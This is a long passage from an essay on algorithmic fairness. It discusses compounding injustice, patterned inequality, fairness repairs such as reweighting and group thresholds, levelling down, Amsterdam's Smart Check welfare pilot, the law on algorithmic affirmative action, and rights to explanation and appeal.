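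Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A person compounds a past injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and thereby make the victim's situation worse. The second condition is easy to meet, so the first usually determines which cases qualify. It covers Aliyah, who lacks the skills an employer wants because the state underfunded her school, and Darnell, who earns too little to qualify for a mortgage because employers have passed him over for being Black.

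Darnell's lender might try replacing income with other predictors, such as credit history, health and marital status, but his low pay may well have damaged all of these. A machine-learning system searching for a substitute for income will tend to find one affected by the same discrimination, unless its developers tell it to look for predictors that also reduce the gap between groups. Hellman still wants lenders to keep searching, because doing so could bring credit to people whom the older methods excluded.

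More accurate data would not help any of the three. Amy does face a higher risk, Aliyah does lack the skills, and Darnell's salary is recorded correctly. A dataset audit that looks for errors will find none in their records.

The principle gives the insurer a moral reason against charging Amy more, but other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman concedes that in hiring and lending it may change the decision only for people who fall just short. She thinks it is decisive in Amy's case, and the cost of not charging her more is small. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, 20 of them victims of abuse, and expects to pay out $600 a year for each victim and $200 for everyone else. It can cover its costs by charging all of them $208. But a rival can then offer the other 980 customers a price of $200, so Hellman suggests that a law may have to bind every insurer. Most US states already have laws of this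 kind.

A lender can also object that it doesn't know why Darnell earns what he does. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason is stronger the more likely it is that injustice explains the correlation. This is reasonable as ethics but awkward for an auditor, who has to find evidence about schools and employers outside the dataset.

### Past wrongs or present patterns

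Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate predictions can be morally troubling, but doubts that this is because they compound injustice. He suspects that Amy's case is troubling for other reasons. She is already badly off through no fault of her own, and it is generally worse to burden such people further, whether their misfortune came from a crime or an illness. Her insurer also seems to accept domestic violence as one more business variable.

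To separate these considerations from Hellman's principle, Eidelson imagines a state that releases prisoners early if a personality test shows a low propensity for violence. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse shaped his personality. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so it is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and no more to blame.

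Aliyah's employer would want skilled staff even in a perfectly just society, so if Eidelson is right, the principle protects Amy but not Aliyah. This threatens more of Hellman's account than it may seem to, because Aliyah's case is much closer to what hiring systems do every day. Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions here.

Eidelson would rather look at a selection system's future effects. He calls inequality "patterned" when the people who are worse off belong disproportionately to a visible social group. He argues that this pattern does harm of its own. Employers who notice that race correlates with qualifications start to judge by race. People who expect to be turned away then have less reason to get qualified, which sustains the correlation. In segregated neighbourhoods, someone who loses a job is also likely to have friends and relatives who can't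 help find another. If the group is stigmatised, everyone else comes to regard its troubles as normal.

Even a system that predicted performance perfectly would sustain this pattern by choosing the people who would perform best. Real systems make it worse by choosing the people who look most likely to perform well, which adds the problem Grant calls evidentiary unfairness.

The two views lead to different verdicts on some practices. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, although no one has wronged them by making them shorter. Hellman's principle gives no grounds for objecting to it, whereas Eidelson can object that it helps keep women out of the job. But his argument depends on consequences. If a bank relaxed its rules and many of its new Black borrowers went bankrupt, the pattern might get worse, and he would then favour the stricter rules.

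Eidelson's view also gives Darnell no complaint of his own. Eidelson accepts this, and says that anti-discrimination law protects particular people because their fortunes are tied to a larger social problem. That is a plausible basis for legislation, but it doesn't explain why Amy seems to have a grievance against her insurer no matter how few women share her situation. Hellman's principle handles her case better. For hiring and lending at scale, Eidelson's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on tracing each applicant's misfortunes to somebody's wrongdoing.

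### Whether bias is mainly a data problem

*Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (Hooker, 2021) disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its data and adds no harm itself. Developers' choices about how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy can also affect accuracy for groups with few cases. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. The same noise can obscure a pattern found in 400 records while barely affecting one found in 9,600.

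Someone who blames the data can reply that these choices would do little harm if the data included more cases from the group. That is probably true, but Hooker argues that changing the design may be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau 2026) also attributes to Hooker two conditions for correcting the data that developers rarely meet: they must know in advance which traits lead to harm, and they must have complete and reliable labels for those traits. The pymetrics data do not meet the second condition because they lack most applicants' race.

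Arriagada-Bruneau also describes an experiment by Degelin and colleagues on systems that recommend research grants. The systems were biased against Black lead researchers even after the experimenters had balanced the data and removed explicit signs of identity. Balancing also lowered the value of the recommendations that Asian and Hispanic researchers received. The experiment is good evidence that balancing a dataset is not enough to remove bias, but weaker evidence that the bias came from something other than data, because the systems were built on BERT, a language model that had been trained on a huge body of text before the experimenters balanced their dataset.

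Other critics think the choice between data and model is too narrow. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) also considers the setting in which people use a system. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores overrode them more often for Black defendants, imposing cash bail that the recommendations had not called for. Cleaner data or a better model would not have prevented this. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* reports the criticism that "debiasing" addresses only some kinds of bias and distracts from harms that may matter more.

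Correcting data can also destroy evidence of bias. Jamie Brandon, whom Arriagada-Bruneau quotes, would rather leave a biased model alone so that analysts can see the bias and report it to people who could change its cause. That is poor advice for a bank about to use the model on real applicants, but the bank can keep an uncorrected copy of its records. If employers do pay group B less, the effect will be visible in that copy.

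## Changing the model until the metric is met

A bank that finds nothing wrong with its records can still change how its model uses them. Developers usually choose one metric and adjust the model until the gap between groups on that metric is small enough.

### Three kinds of repair

Developers can act before training by reweighting the data, so that some past cases count for more than others. In the two groups of 1,000 patients used earlier to show why metrics conflict, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B fell ill, which is 35% overall. A common formula gives each patient the weight

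(group's share of all patients × outcome's share of all patients) ÷ share of patients who have both.

A sick patient in group A gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.35) ÷ 0.25, or 0.7, so its 500 sick patients count as 350. A sick patient in group B gets a weight of 1.75, so its 200 sick patients also count as 350. The algorithm then learns from data in which both groups fall ill equally often, although their real rates differ.

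Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training leaves the data unchanged but restricts that search to models whose gap between groups stays below a limit. One method trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty on the errors that widen it, and trains again.

The last kind of repair keeps the scores and sets a different threshold for each group. The hospital might flag patients in group A who score above 0.6 and patients in group B who score above 0.4. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), separate thresholds achieve demographic parity or equal false positive rates with the smallest loss of utility.

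These methods may differ less than they seem to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites research by Lohaus and others in which several methods for achieving demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals. A constraint applied during training may therefore implicitly set a separate threshold for each group.

### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

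In the example of two groups of 1,000, one option was to raise group B's false positive rate to match group A's. The system would then satisfy equalized odds by wrongly flagging 120 more people, which helps no one. If flagged people are jailed, 120 more people would be in jail.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off when the loss isn't needed to help anyone else. They illustrate it with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 patients of each race will develop cancer, and the system catches 80 of the cases among white patients and 60 among Black patients. The hospital can catch 70 among Black patients by flagging more of the doubtful cases, but this leads to some unnecessary scans. If it isn't willing to order any more scans, it can close the remaining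 gap only by ignoring doubtful cases among white patients until it catches just 70 of their cancers too. Ten more white patients then have an undetected cancer, and no Black patient is better off.

A developer can end up doing this without intending to. Equality metrics require equal rates across groups but don't specify what the rate should be, so a model satisfies demographic parity whether it flags everybody or nobody. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the metric, and accuracy suffers least when they change the least certain decisions in both groups.

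Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 20 flags, and the threshold is 0.5. Reversing the decision on someone who scores 0.55 or 0.45 adds 0.1 errors on average, while flagging someone who scores 0.3 adds 0.4. If the developer removes ten flags at 0.55 from the group with more flags and adds ten at 0.45 to the other, the model makes two more errors on average. If the developer instead adds all 20 flags to the second group, ten at 0.45 and ten at 0.3, it makes five more.

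To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data. They made the models complex enough to tell men and women apart, then tried three metrics. Each time, the gap narrowed partly because results improved for one sex and partly because they got worse for the other. Reweighting with IBM's toolkit had the same effect. They also cite an image recognition study by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods reduced the gap by catching fewer true cases in every group. An auditor who sees only the size of the gap can't detect this, because a system that misses half the cancers in each group has a gap of zero.

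Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with a minimum rate, such as catching at least 75% of cancers in every group. Lowering any group's rate then doesn't help a developer meet the goal. In the census data, they could raise the selection rate for women to the level that the standard repair produced without lowering it for men. Raising it to the men's rate reduced accuracy more.

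This is a good answer for cancer screening, where flagging one more person takes nothing from anyone else. But an employer with ten jobs to fill can't select more women without selecting fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't count the men's loss as levelling down, because it is needed to help someone else.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down is sometimes justified, depending on why people do it. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed it. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could have them. In both places everyone lost the same thing, but Jackson was defending a racial hierarchy and Benton County was protesting against unequal treatment. A developer could make a similar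 protest by withholding a model from everyone until it worked for the group it served worst. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers seldom give such a reason, and that most levelling down in machine learning is unintentional.

### Why error rates follow the distribution of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equalizing error rates across groups, even when developers do it knowingly. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose a threshold by weighing the harms of mistakes, and apply it to everyone. If the threshold is right for each person, moving it for any group makes some of that group's members worse off.

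An expanded version of the article, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), shows this with diabetes data from about 15,000 American adults. Doctors can test anyone, but the blood test is a nuisance for people who are very unlikely to have the disease. Researchers have suggested testing everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
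| Tested, at a threshold of 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
| False positive rate, at a threshold of 1.5% | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold needed to test 75% of the group | 2.2% | 1.0% |

(A "false positive" here is someone without diabetes who gets the test.)

The single threshold fails both demographic parity and equalized odds. The two thresholds in the last row would achieve demographic parity, but some Asian Americans with a risk of 2% would go untested, and some white Americans would have a test that isn't worth the trouble. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that using two thresholds would harm people in both groups.

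The gap appears because an error rate depends on everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, while only the treatment of people near the threshold reveals a decision-maker's standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

A developer can therefore lower a group's false positive rate by making the group's scores less informative. Suppose a court detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30%. In a group of 100 defendants, 50 have a risk of 40% and 50 have a risk of 10%. The court detains the first 50, of whom 30 would not have reoffended. Of the other 50, 45 would not have reoffended. The court has therefore detained 30 of the 75 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 40%. If the developer discards the information that separates the two halves, everyone gets a score of 25%, so the court detains no one and the false positive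 rate is zero.

Corbett-Davies and Goel did something similar with the Broward County data, using a model that predicts arrests for violent offences. They made the scores of Black defendants less precise until the false positive rate matched that of white defendants. Given one Black defendant who was later arrested for violence and one who wasn't, the model then gave the first a higher risk score 57% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 76% before. The defendants it would have detained were no longer the most dangerous ones.

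A group's false positive rate can also fall because of a change that harms the group and does not make its treatment fairer. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly by Black people who pose little risk of violence. On ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to the white rate of 23% if police had arrested about 1,640 more Black residents who then got low risk scores and were not arrested again.

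Corbett-Davies and Goel's claim that equalizing false positive rates can hurt the group it is supposed to help is harder to assess. To equalize the rates in Broward County, a court would have to set a higher risk threshold for detaining Black defendants, and so would release some of them who are higher risk. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so Corbett-Davies and Goel expect Black communities to suffer most of the resulting harm.

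The patient in the diabetes example bears the burden of the test and also gets the benefit, whereas in court the defendant bears the burden of detention and other people benefit. A Black defendant who would have stayed out of trouble therefore gains from the higher threshold. Whether the group as a whole loses depends on how one weighs that defendant's interests against the neighbours'. Corbett-Davies and Goel also assume that the risk estimates are right, which is doubtful where police records are skewed. They acknowledge this and, like Long, accept that separate thresholds could be justified if detention does more damage in one group.

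Their general point holds despite these doubts, because a developer who wants to reduce a particular harm can aim at it directly. The expanded article proves that if a college wants a class that is both diverse and well prepared, imposing one of several popular definitions of fairness almost always gives it less of both than it could have had. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a well-known method for equalizing error rates. Enforcing the metric often fails to produce the distribution of outcomes it was chosen to achieve.

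### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a repaired model on people applying for welfare. The city wanted a model, instead of caseworkers, to decide which applications deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city had reason to be careful, because an earlier national system had contributed to childcare benefit fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over this in 2021.

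The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the model, called Smart Check, and published their findings in 2025. The city could not share applicants' data under privacy law, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals.

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not on sex or nationality. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose a metric called false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by *everyone* in the group. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications were in order. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives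 these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch | Ratio (not Dutch ÷ Dutch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| False positive share (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The model looked less biased against foreigners by the city's metric than by its false positive rate. In the last measurement, Dutch applicants fared worse.

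In 2022 the city tried the model on recent applications, without any consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished MIT Technology Review's story.

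The developers responded by reweighting the data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had been in order. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model had also already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference widened. The city hadn't checked how the model treated parents.

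The city had also asked welfare recipients for their opinion. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and to leave out age. The council still opposed the project and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It added that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the project.

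From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

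Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that reweighting made Smart Check biased against women, though it is better evidence that a gap closed on one set of applications may reopen on the next.

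When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". The Participation Council had always thought the existing process was discriminatory too. But it objected to subjecting people on welfare to such an experiment at all, and no choice of weights could have met that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied.

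### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Developers can reduce a gap without making a model less accurate. If they train a model many times, with a different random starting point or a slightly different set of variables, they often get many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose two lending models are each correct for about 85% of applicants. One rejects 30% of the reliable borrowers in group B and the other rejects 22%, with little difference between them in group A. The bank loses no accuracy by choosing the second. Similarly, the hospital models that predicted cost and illness were all reasonably accurate but selected very different numbers of Black patients.

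This is the best argument for repair, and it fits the last step of a US disparate-impact case, which depends on whether an equally effective alternative existed. A company that has never compared its model with others has little basis for claiming that none exists.

A developer who compares 100 models on one sample will probably pick one whose gap is small partly by chance, so the developer should measure that gap again on new data. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that picking the most accurate model whose gap is below a fixed limit is likely to level down, just as a constraint would. A developer can guard against this by reporting each group's rates before and after the change, rather than only the gap between groups. Because of Chouldechova's identity, some other gap will usually remain when base rates differ, whichever model the developer picks.

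### Metrics as warnings

Many of these problems arise when a developer treats a metric as a target. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use metrics only to highlight differences between groups, and ask separately why a difference would be wrong. They describe six accounts of what makes discrimination wrong and consider none of them complete.

The remedy depends on why the discrimination is wrong. If a fire service rejects women because women are on average less strong, one objection is that it relies on a crude generalisation when it could test each applicant's fitness, and the remedy is then to test everyone. A lower cut-off for women might produce the same selection rate, but the service would still be judging applicants by the average for their sex. If the problem is that managers hold women in contempt, neither the test nor the lower cut-off addresses it.

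Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept metrics as warnings. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that metrics work even as warnings, because a group's high false positive rate may reflect only a higher base rate. A disparity therefore needs further investigation, but the metric is still worth calculating. Amsterdam found a problem by comparing error rates before its model had scored any live applications, and that comparison did more good than the repair that followed.

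### Whether a repair is affirmative action

All three kinds of repair require the developer to know each person's group, and two of them usually treat people differently because of it. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that US courts will probably regard such methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". In cases about university admissions, courts had increasingly demanded that institutions consider each applicant individually, and had forbidden them to give race a fixed numerical weight, whatever the purpose. These rulings are a problem for algorithms, which work with numerical weights. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) finds the law unclear on whether an employer may use race in a model to cancel out a disparate impact the model would otherwise have. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further and barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

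A moral objection underlies the legal one. If a bank lends to one person but refuses another with the same estimated risk because of race, the second person seems to have a complaint of direct discrimination. They may not think that the bank's wish to improve a metric justifies the refusal.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, replies that this reasoning is circular. Calling a repair affirmative action implies that it discriminates against white people and therefore needs a special justification, which the law makes very hard to provide. It also implies that the model was neutral before anyone thought about race. But people chose its target, data and variables, and other reasonable choices would have ranked the applicants differently. White applicants were not entitled to the first ranking, so a developer who removes an unfair obstacle for Black applicants has not taken away anything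 that belonged to white applicants.

Kim's reply works well for some repairs and less well for others. The makers of the hospital system replaced cost with a target that included health because they knew the old target disadvantaged Black patients. But the new model applied one rule to everyone, and a white patient who lost a place to a sicker Black patient had no claim to that place. Separate thresholds are harder to defend, because the developer accepts the score as a fair estimate and then overrides it for one group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

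But American law has not always required ignoring group membership. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that treats equal scores alike is stricter with women than with men of the same risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court approved the practice in a sentencing case because it made the estimates more accurate. The court did not rule on whether the practice violated equal protection.

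## Asking what each affected person is owed

Even after developers repair a model so that one group fares no worse than another, a defendant can still object to going to jail for a crime he has not committed. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether courts would be right to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it.

The defendant's complaint is non-comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction between comparative and non-comparative claims to Joel Feinberg, who noted that what a person is due sometimes depends on other people and sometimes doesn't. A runner deserves first prize only if nobody else was faster, but a learner driver who passes the test should get a licence however the other learners did. An innocent person's claim to stay out of jail likewise doesn't depend on how others are treated.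 A court that jailed innocent people of every race at the same rate would still wrong each of them, even though it satisfied a fairness metric.

The defendant's complaint is no weaker if we reserve the word "fairness" for comparisons and call this a matter of justice instead. Feinberg counted both comparative and noncomparative claims as claims of justice. US constitutional law also covers both, since equal protection largely deals with comparisons and due process with how the state should treat a person regardless of what happens to others.

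### Jail for a predicted crime

Narayanan sets out the objection that when a state detains people because of predicted crimes, it stops respecting them as responsible agents who can still decide not to offend. Making the score more accurate, or equally accurate across groups, does not answer this objection. Narayanan does not say whether courts should detain people because of such predictions.

Most courts assume that pretrial detention is justified if it prevents enough harm. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, accept that assumption and ask how much risk a defendant must pose to justify detention. They take two principles from existing law. Detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts, and because the law forbids punishment before trial, a court may not discount the harm to the defendant. To compare the harms, they asked people to choose between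 being the victim of a certain crime and spending a certain time in jail.

The reasoning can be put as a formula. If people consider a crime as bad as *d* days in jail, then detaining someone for *D* days does more good than harm only if

chance that detention prevents the crime > *D* ÷ *d*.

Suppose people thought a robbery was as bad as 30 days in jail. Detaining a man for 90 days would then do as much harm as three robberies, so it would be wrong even if he were certain to commit one. If the crime were as bad as 900 days in jail, the same detention could be justified only if the chance of his committing it were above 10%.

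Stevenson and Mayson's respondents disliked jail so much that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. About six in ten of the defendants COMPAS flagged in Broward County were arrested again within two years, for offences of any kind. Their chance of committing a serious crime in the weeks or months before trial was much lower.

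The survey depends on how well people can imagine a month in jail, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give other results. But a court that sets a threshold has already weighed jail against crime, whether or not it admits this. Studies comparing judges with software usually avoid weighing the two. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which Narayanan quotes, Jon Kleinberg and others simulated what would happen if judges followed an algorithm's predictions. They found that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the jail rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime, and racial disparities would shrink as well. That is a good reason to prefer the algorithm to the judges, but not a reason to detain the 58% who would still be in jail.

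### A tool that works

An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would select about half of every group, rejecting half of the good workers and selecting half of the bad ones in each. This would pass the four-fifths rule and satisfy equalized odds.

Narayanan suspects that some hiring software is not much better than a coin flip, and has called such products "elaborate random number generators". Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether the scores predict how well people do the job. In 2021, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which rates applicants from videos. When they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same recording, the score rose sharply. A test of one product can't show how the others work, but a vendor with good evidence of validity has a strong reason to publish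 it.

How these hiring tools wrong an applicant is less obvious, since nobody is owed a job and an openly announced lottery might be acceptable. Narayanan argues that the tools demean people, who have to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work on it. Employers mostly use the tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls on people with lower incomes, which fairness metrics don't capture because they measure one system at a time.

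Employers can answer that interviews don't predict performance well either. Narayanan agrees, and thinks this is why many employers don't care whether the software works. The software saves money, helps in court and lets them avoid admitting they don't know how to choose. If applicants have a claim to a sensible procedure, a bad interview violates that claim too.

Nobody can claim a right to a tool that is never wrong. The hospital's system in the first example missed 200 of the 500 patients who needed care, and even a much better one would miss some. A missed patient can reasonably ask whether the hospital could have done better without an unreasonable burden, and whether there was any way to get the mistake corrected.

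### Being judged on more than group statistics

Some people object to even an accurate score because it is based on what others with similar records have done. But judges and interviewers also generalise from past cases, so a ban on all such reasoning would prevent human decisions too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several narrower demands. Some philosophers would forbid only inferences from membership in certain groups, such as races. Others would have decision-makers use more detailed statistics. Eidelson allows generalisations about race or sex, provided the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart. For example, a defendant may have cut off his old friends and kept a job for a year, but the court's questionnaire may not cover either. A developer could add questions about both, but some choices are too unusual to appear in any dataset,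 and Eidelson would still require the court to consider them.

Better statistics also can't settle how much a person is to blame. According to Narayanan, judges who override risk scores often do so for moral reasons, such as believing that young defendants are less culpable. Youth can make a defendant both more likely to reoffend and less blameworthy, but a risk score reflects only the likelihood of reoffending.

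### An explanation

Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated COMPAS scores, so a defendant could not check the calculation. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls "informed self-advocacy". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, people need to know how an institution will decide so that they can plan, and how it decided so that they can correct errors. For example, a borrower needs to know the bank's general criteria in order to plan and, if she is turned down, which entries in her file counted against her.

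David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl suggest a different reason, that respect for people may require giving them access to the factors behind a decision. If a bank checked its files so carefully that no explanation ever revealed a mistake, explanations would be useless for correcting errors, but the bank might still owe them out of respect. Renée Jorgensen adds that in criminal cases the law has to be public to be legitimate, and a secret formula is not public.

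Other philosophers doubt that software can supply the explanations people want. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise two sceptical chapters in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which also includes Narayanan's essay. David Danks argues that explanations are valuable in general, but not the kind that "explainable AI" produces. Emily Sullivan fears that a duty to explain every decision would lead to a "tyranny of rationalization". Shea (2026), reviewing the volume for *Philosophy in Review*, takes her to mean that bureaucracies might use software to explain the outcomes they prefer. A bank could then give a plausible reason for every refusal without telling anyone how to contest it.

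These are good objections to a rule that a bank can satisfy by printing a paragraph. They don't apply to telling a borrower which income figure the bank used, because she can check that figure against her payslip.

Human decision-makers are also hard to understand, and they may invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether software should have to meet a higher standard. If it shouldn't, people are still owed reasons for decisions made by software, and a loan officer who refuses to give reasons also does something wrong.

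### A hearing and an appeal

An explanation is of little use to someone who cannot appeal the decision. Narayanan gives the example of the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. He presents it as one of many cases in which governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal.

A bias audit might have given some warning, because most of the accused came from migrant families. But even if Dutch and migrant families had been accused at the same rate, a wrongly accused parent would still have needed an official who could read her documents and withdraw the accusation.

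Narayanan reports that campaigners have found it much harder to get institutions to offer appeals and similar protections than to get them to fix statistical disparities. Appeals require staff, and many institutions bought the software to reduce staffing. He and Sayash Kapoor have repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to small print that requires a human to make the final decision. He does not claim to know how much efficiency an institution should give up for better appeals, and says few researchers have tried to measure what human involvement costs.

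Some philosophers think that people are owed a human decision-maker from the start. Linda Eggert argues that machines have no moral duties and cannot appreciate the moral significance of their actions. But a human may not help if the rules leave no room for judgment. Viana Ferguson, who moderated content for Facebook, saw a picture of a white family with a Black child, captioned "a home is ...". She could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together.

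Ferguson lacked discretion, but discretion has its own risks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that only 10% of judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode its predictions. If most overrides make decisions worse, it may be better to let software decide routine cases and give people a right to a human hearing when they contest the result. That would not satisfy Eggert in a criminal court, where a defendant may want someone who understands what jail means to take responsibility for sending him there.

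### The same rejection everywhere

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose data happens to include several borrowers called Jamila who failed to repay. The bank's software then marks down anyone with that name, and the bank refuses a loan to a reliable Jamila. In the example, the name has no connection with race or any other sensitive trait. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such an arbitrary rejection is not in itself a moral problem, since Jamila can go to another bank. It becomes one when every bank uses the same software, or different software trained on the same data, because she then can't borrow from anyone.

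Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the argument, mainly as it applies to hiring. They point out that employers have a limited number of jobs. Suppose two employers with ten jobs each receive applications from the same 100 people, and each screens out half. If they share a tool, 50 people fail both screens. If they use unrelated tools, only about 25 do. But there are 20 jobs in either case, so 80 people end up without one.

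Creel thinks it matters how many people get past the software and are considered by a human. She argues that those shut out could reasonably reject a shared system if some easily adopted alternative reduced exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the screening stage usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job, although it may bring encouragement or interview practice. If jobs are what matters, the alternative only moves the exclusion to other people.

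They also doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. A decent algorithm accounts for new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings change. Separate algorithms can be less responsive. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still out of work.

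This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that shared software must leave more people unemployed. It is less convincing in the case of Jamila, whose name stays the same each year and whose bank does not have a decent algorithm. It also matters who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which many firms with independent algorithms together choose better candidates than they would with one shared algorithm of the same quality. A good candidate is less likely to end up without a job when the firms make different mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan object that real algorithms tend to make similar mistakes, and that a shared system could average many algorithms and do better still, though they admit that building one may not be practical.

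Their counting argument also works only if the number of places is fixed, and they leave criminal justice and medicine to later work. A welfare agency has no fixed number of fraud accusations to make. If five agencies rely on the same faulty record, a person may face five accusations without anyone else being spared one.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, object to a shared test even when it is accurate. They use Bernard Williams's story of a society in which warriors have all the wealth and respect, and a contest at the age of sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same training, a child with a talent for writing or crafts would have nowhere to use it. Following Joseph Fishkin, they call the contest a severe bottleneck, because it controls access to nearly everything and there is no way around it. Their complaint would stand however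 many warriors were chosen, because there would still be only one way to succeed. No single employer can fix that, so the complaint is better addressed to a regulator or a government.

### Studying the institution that decides

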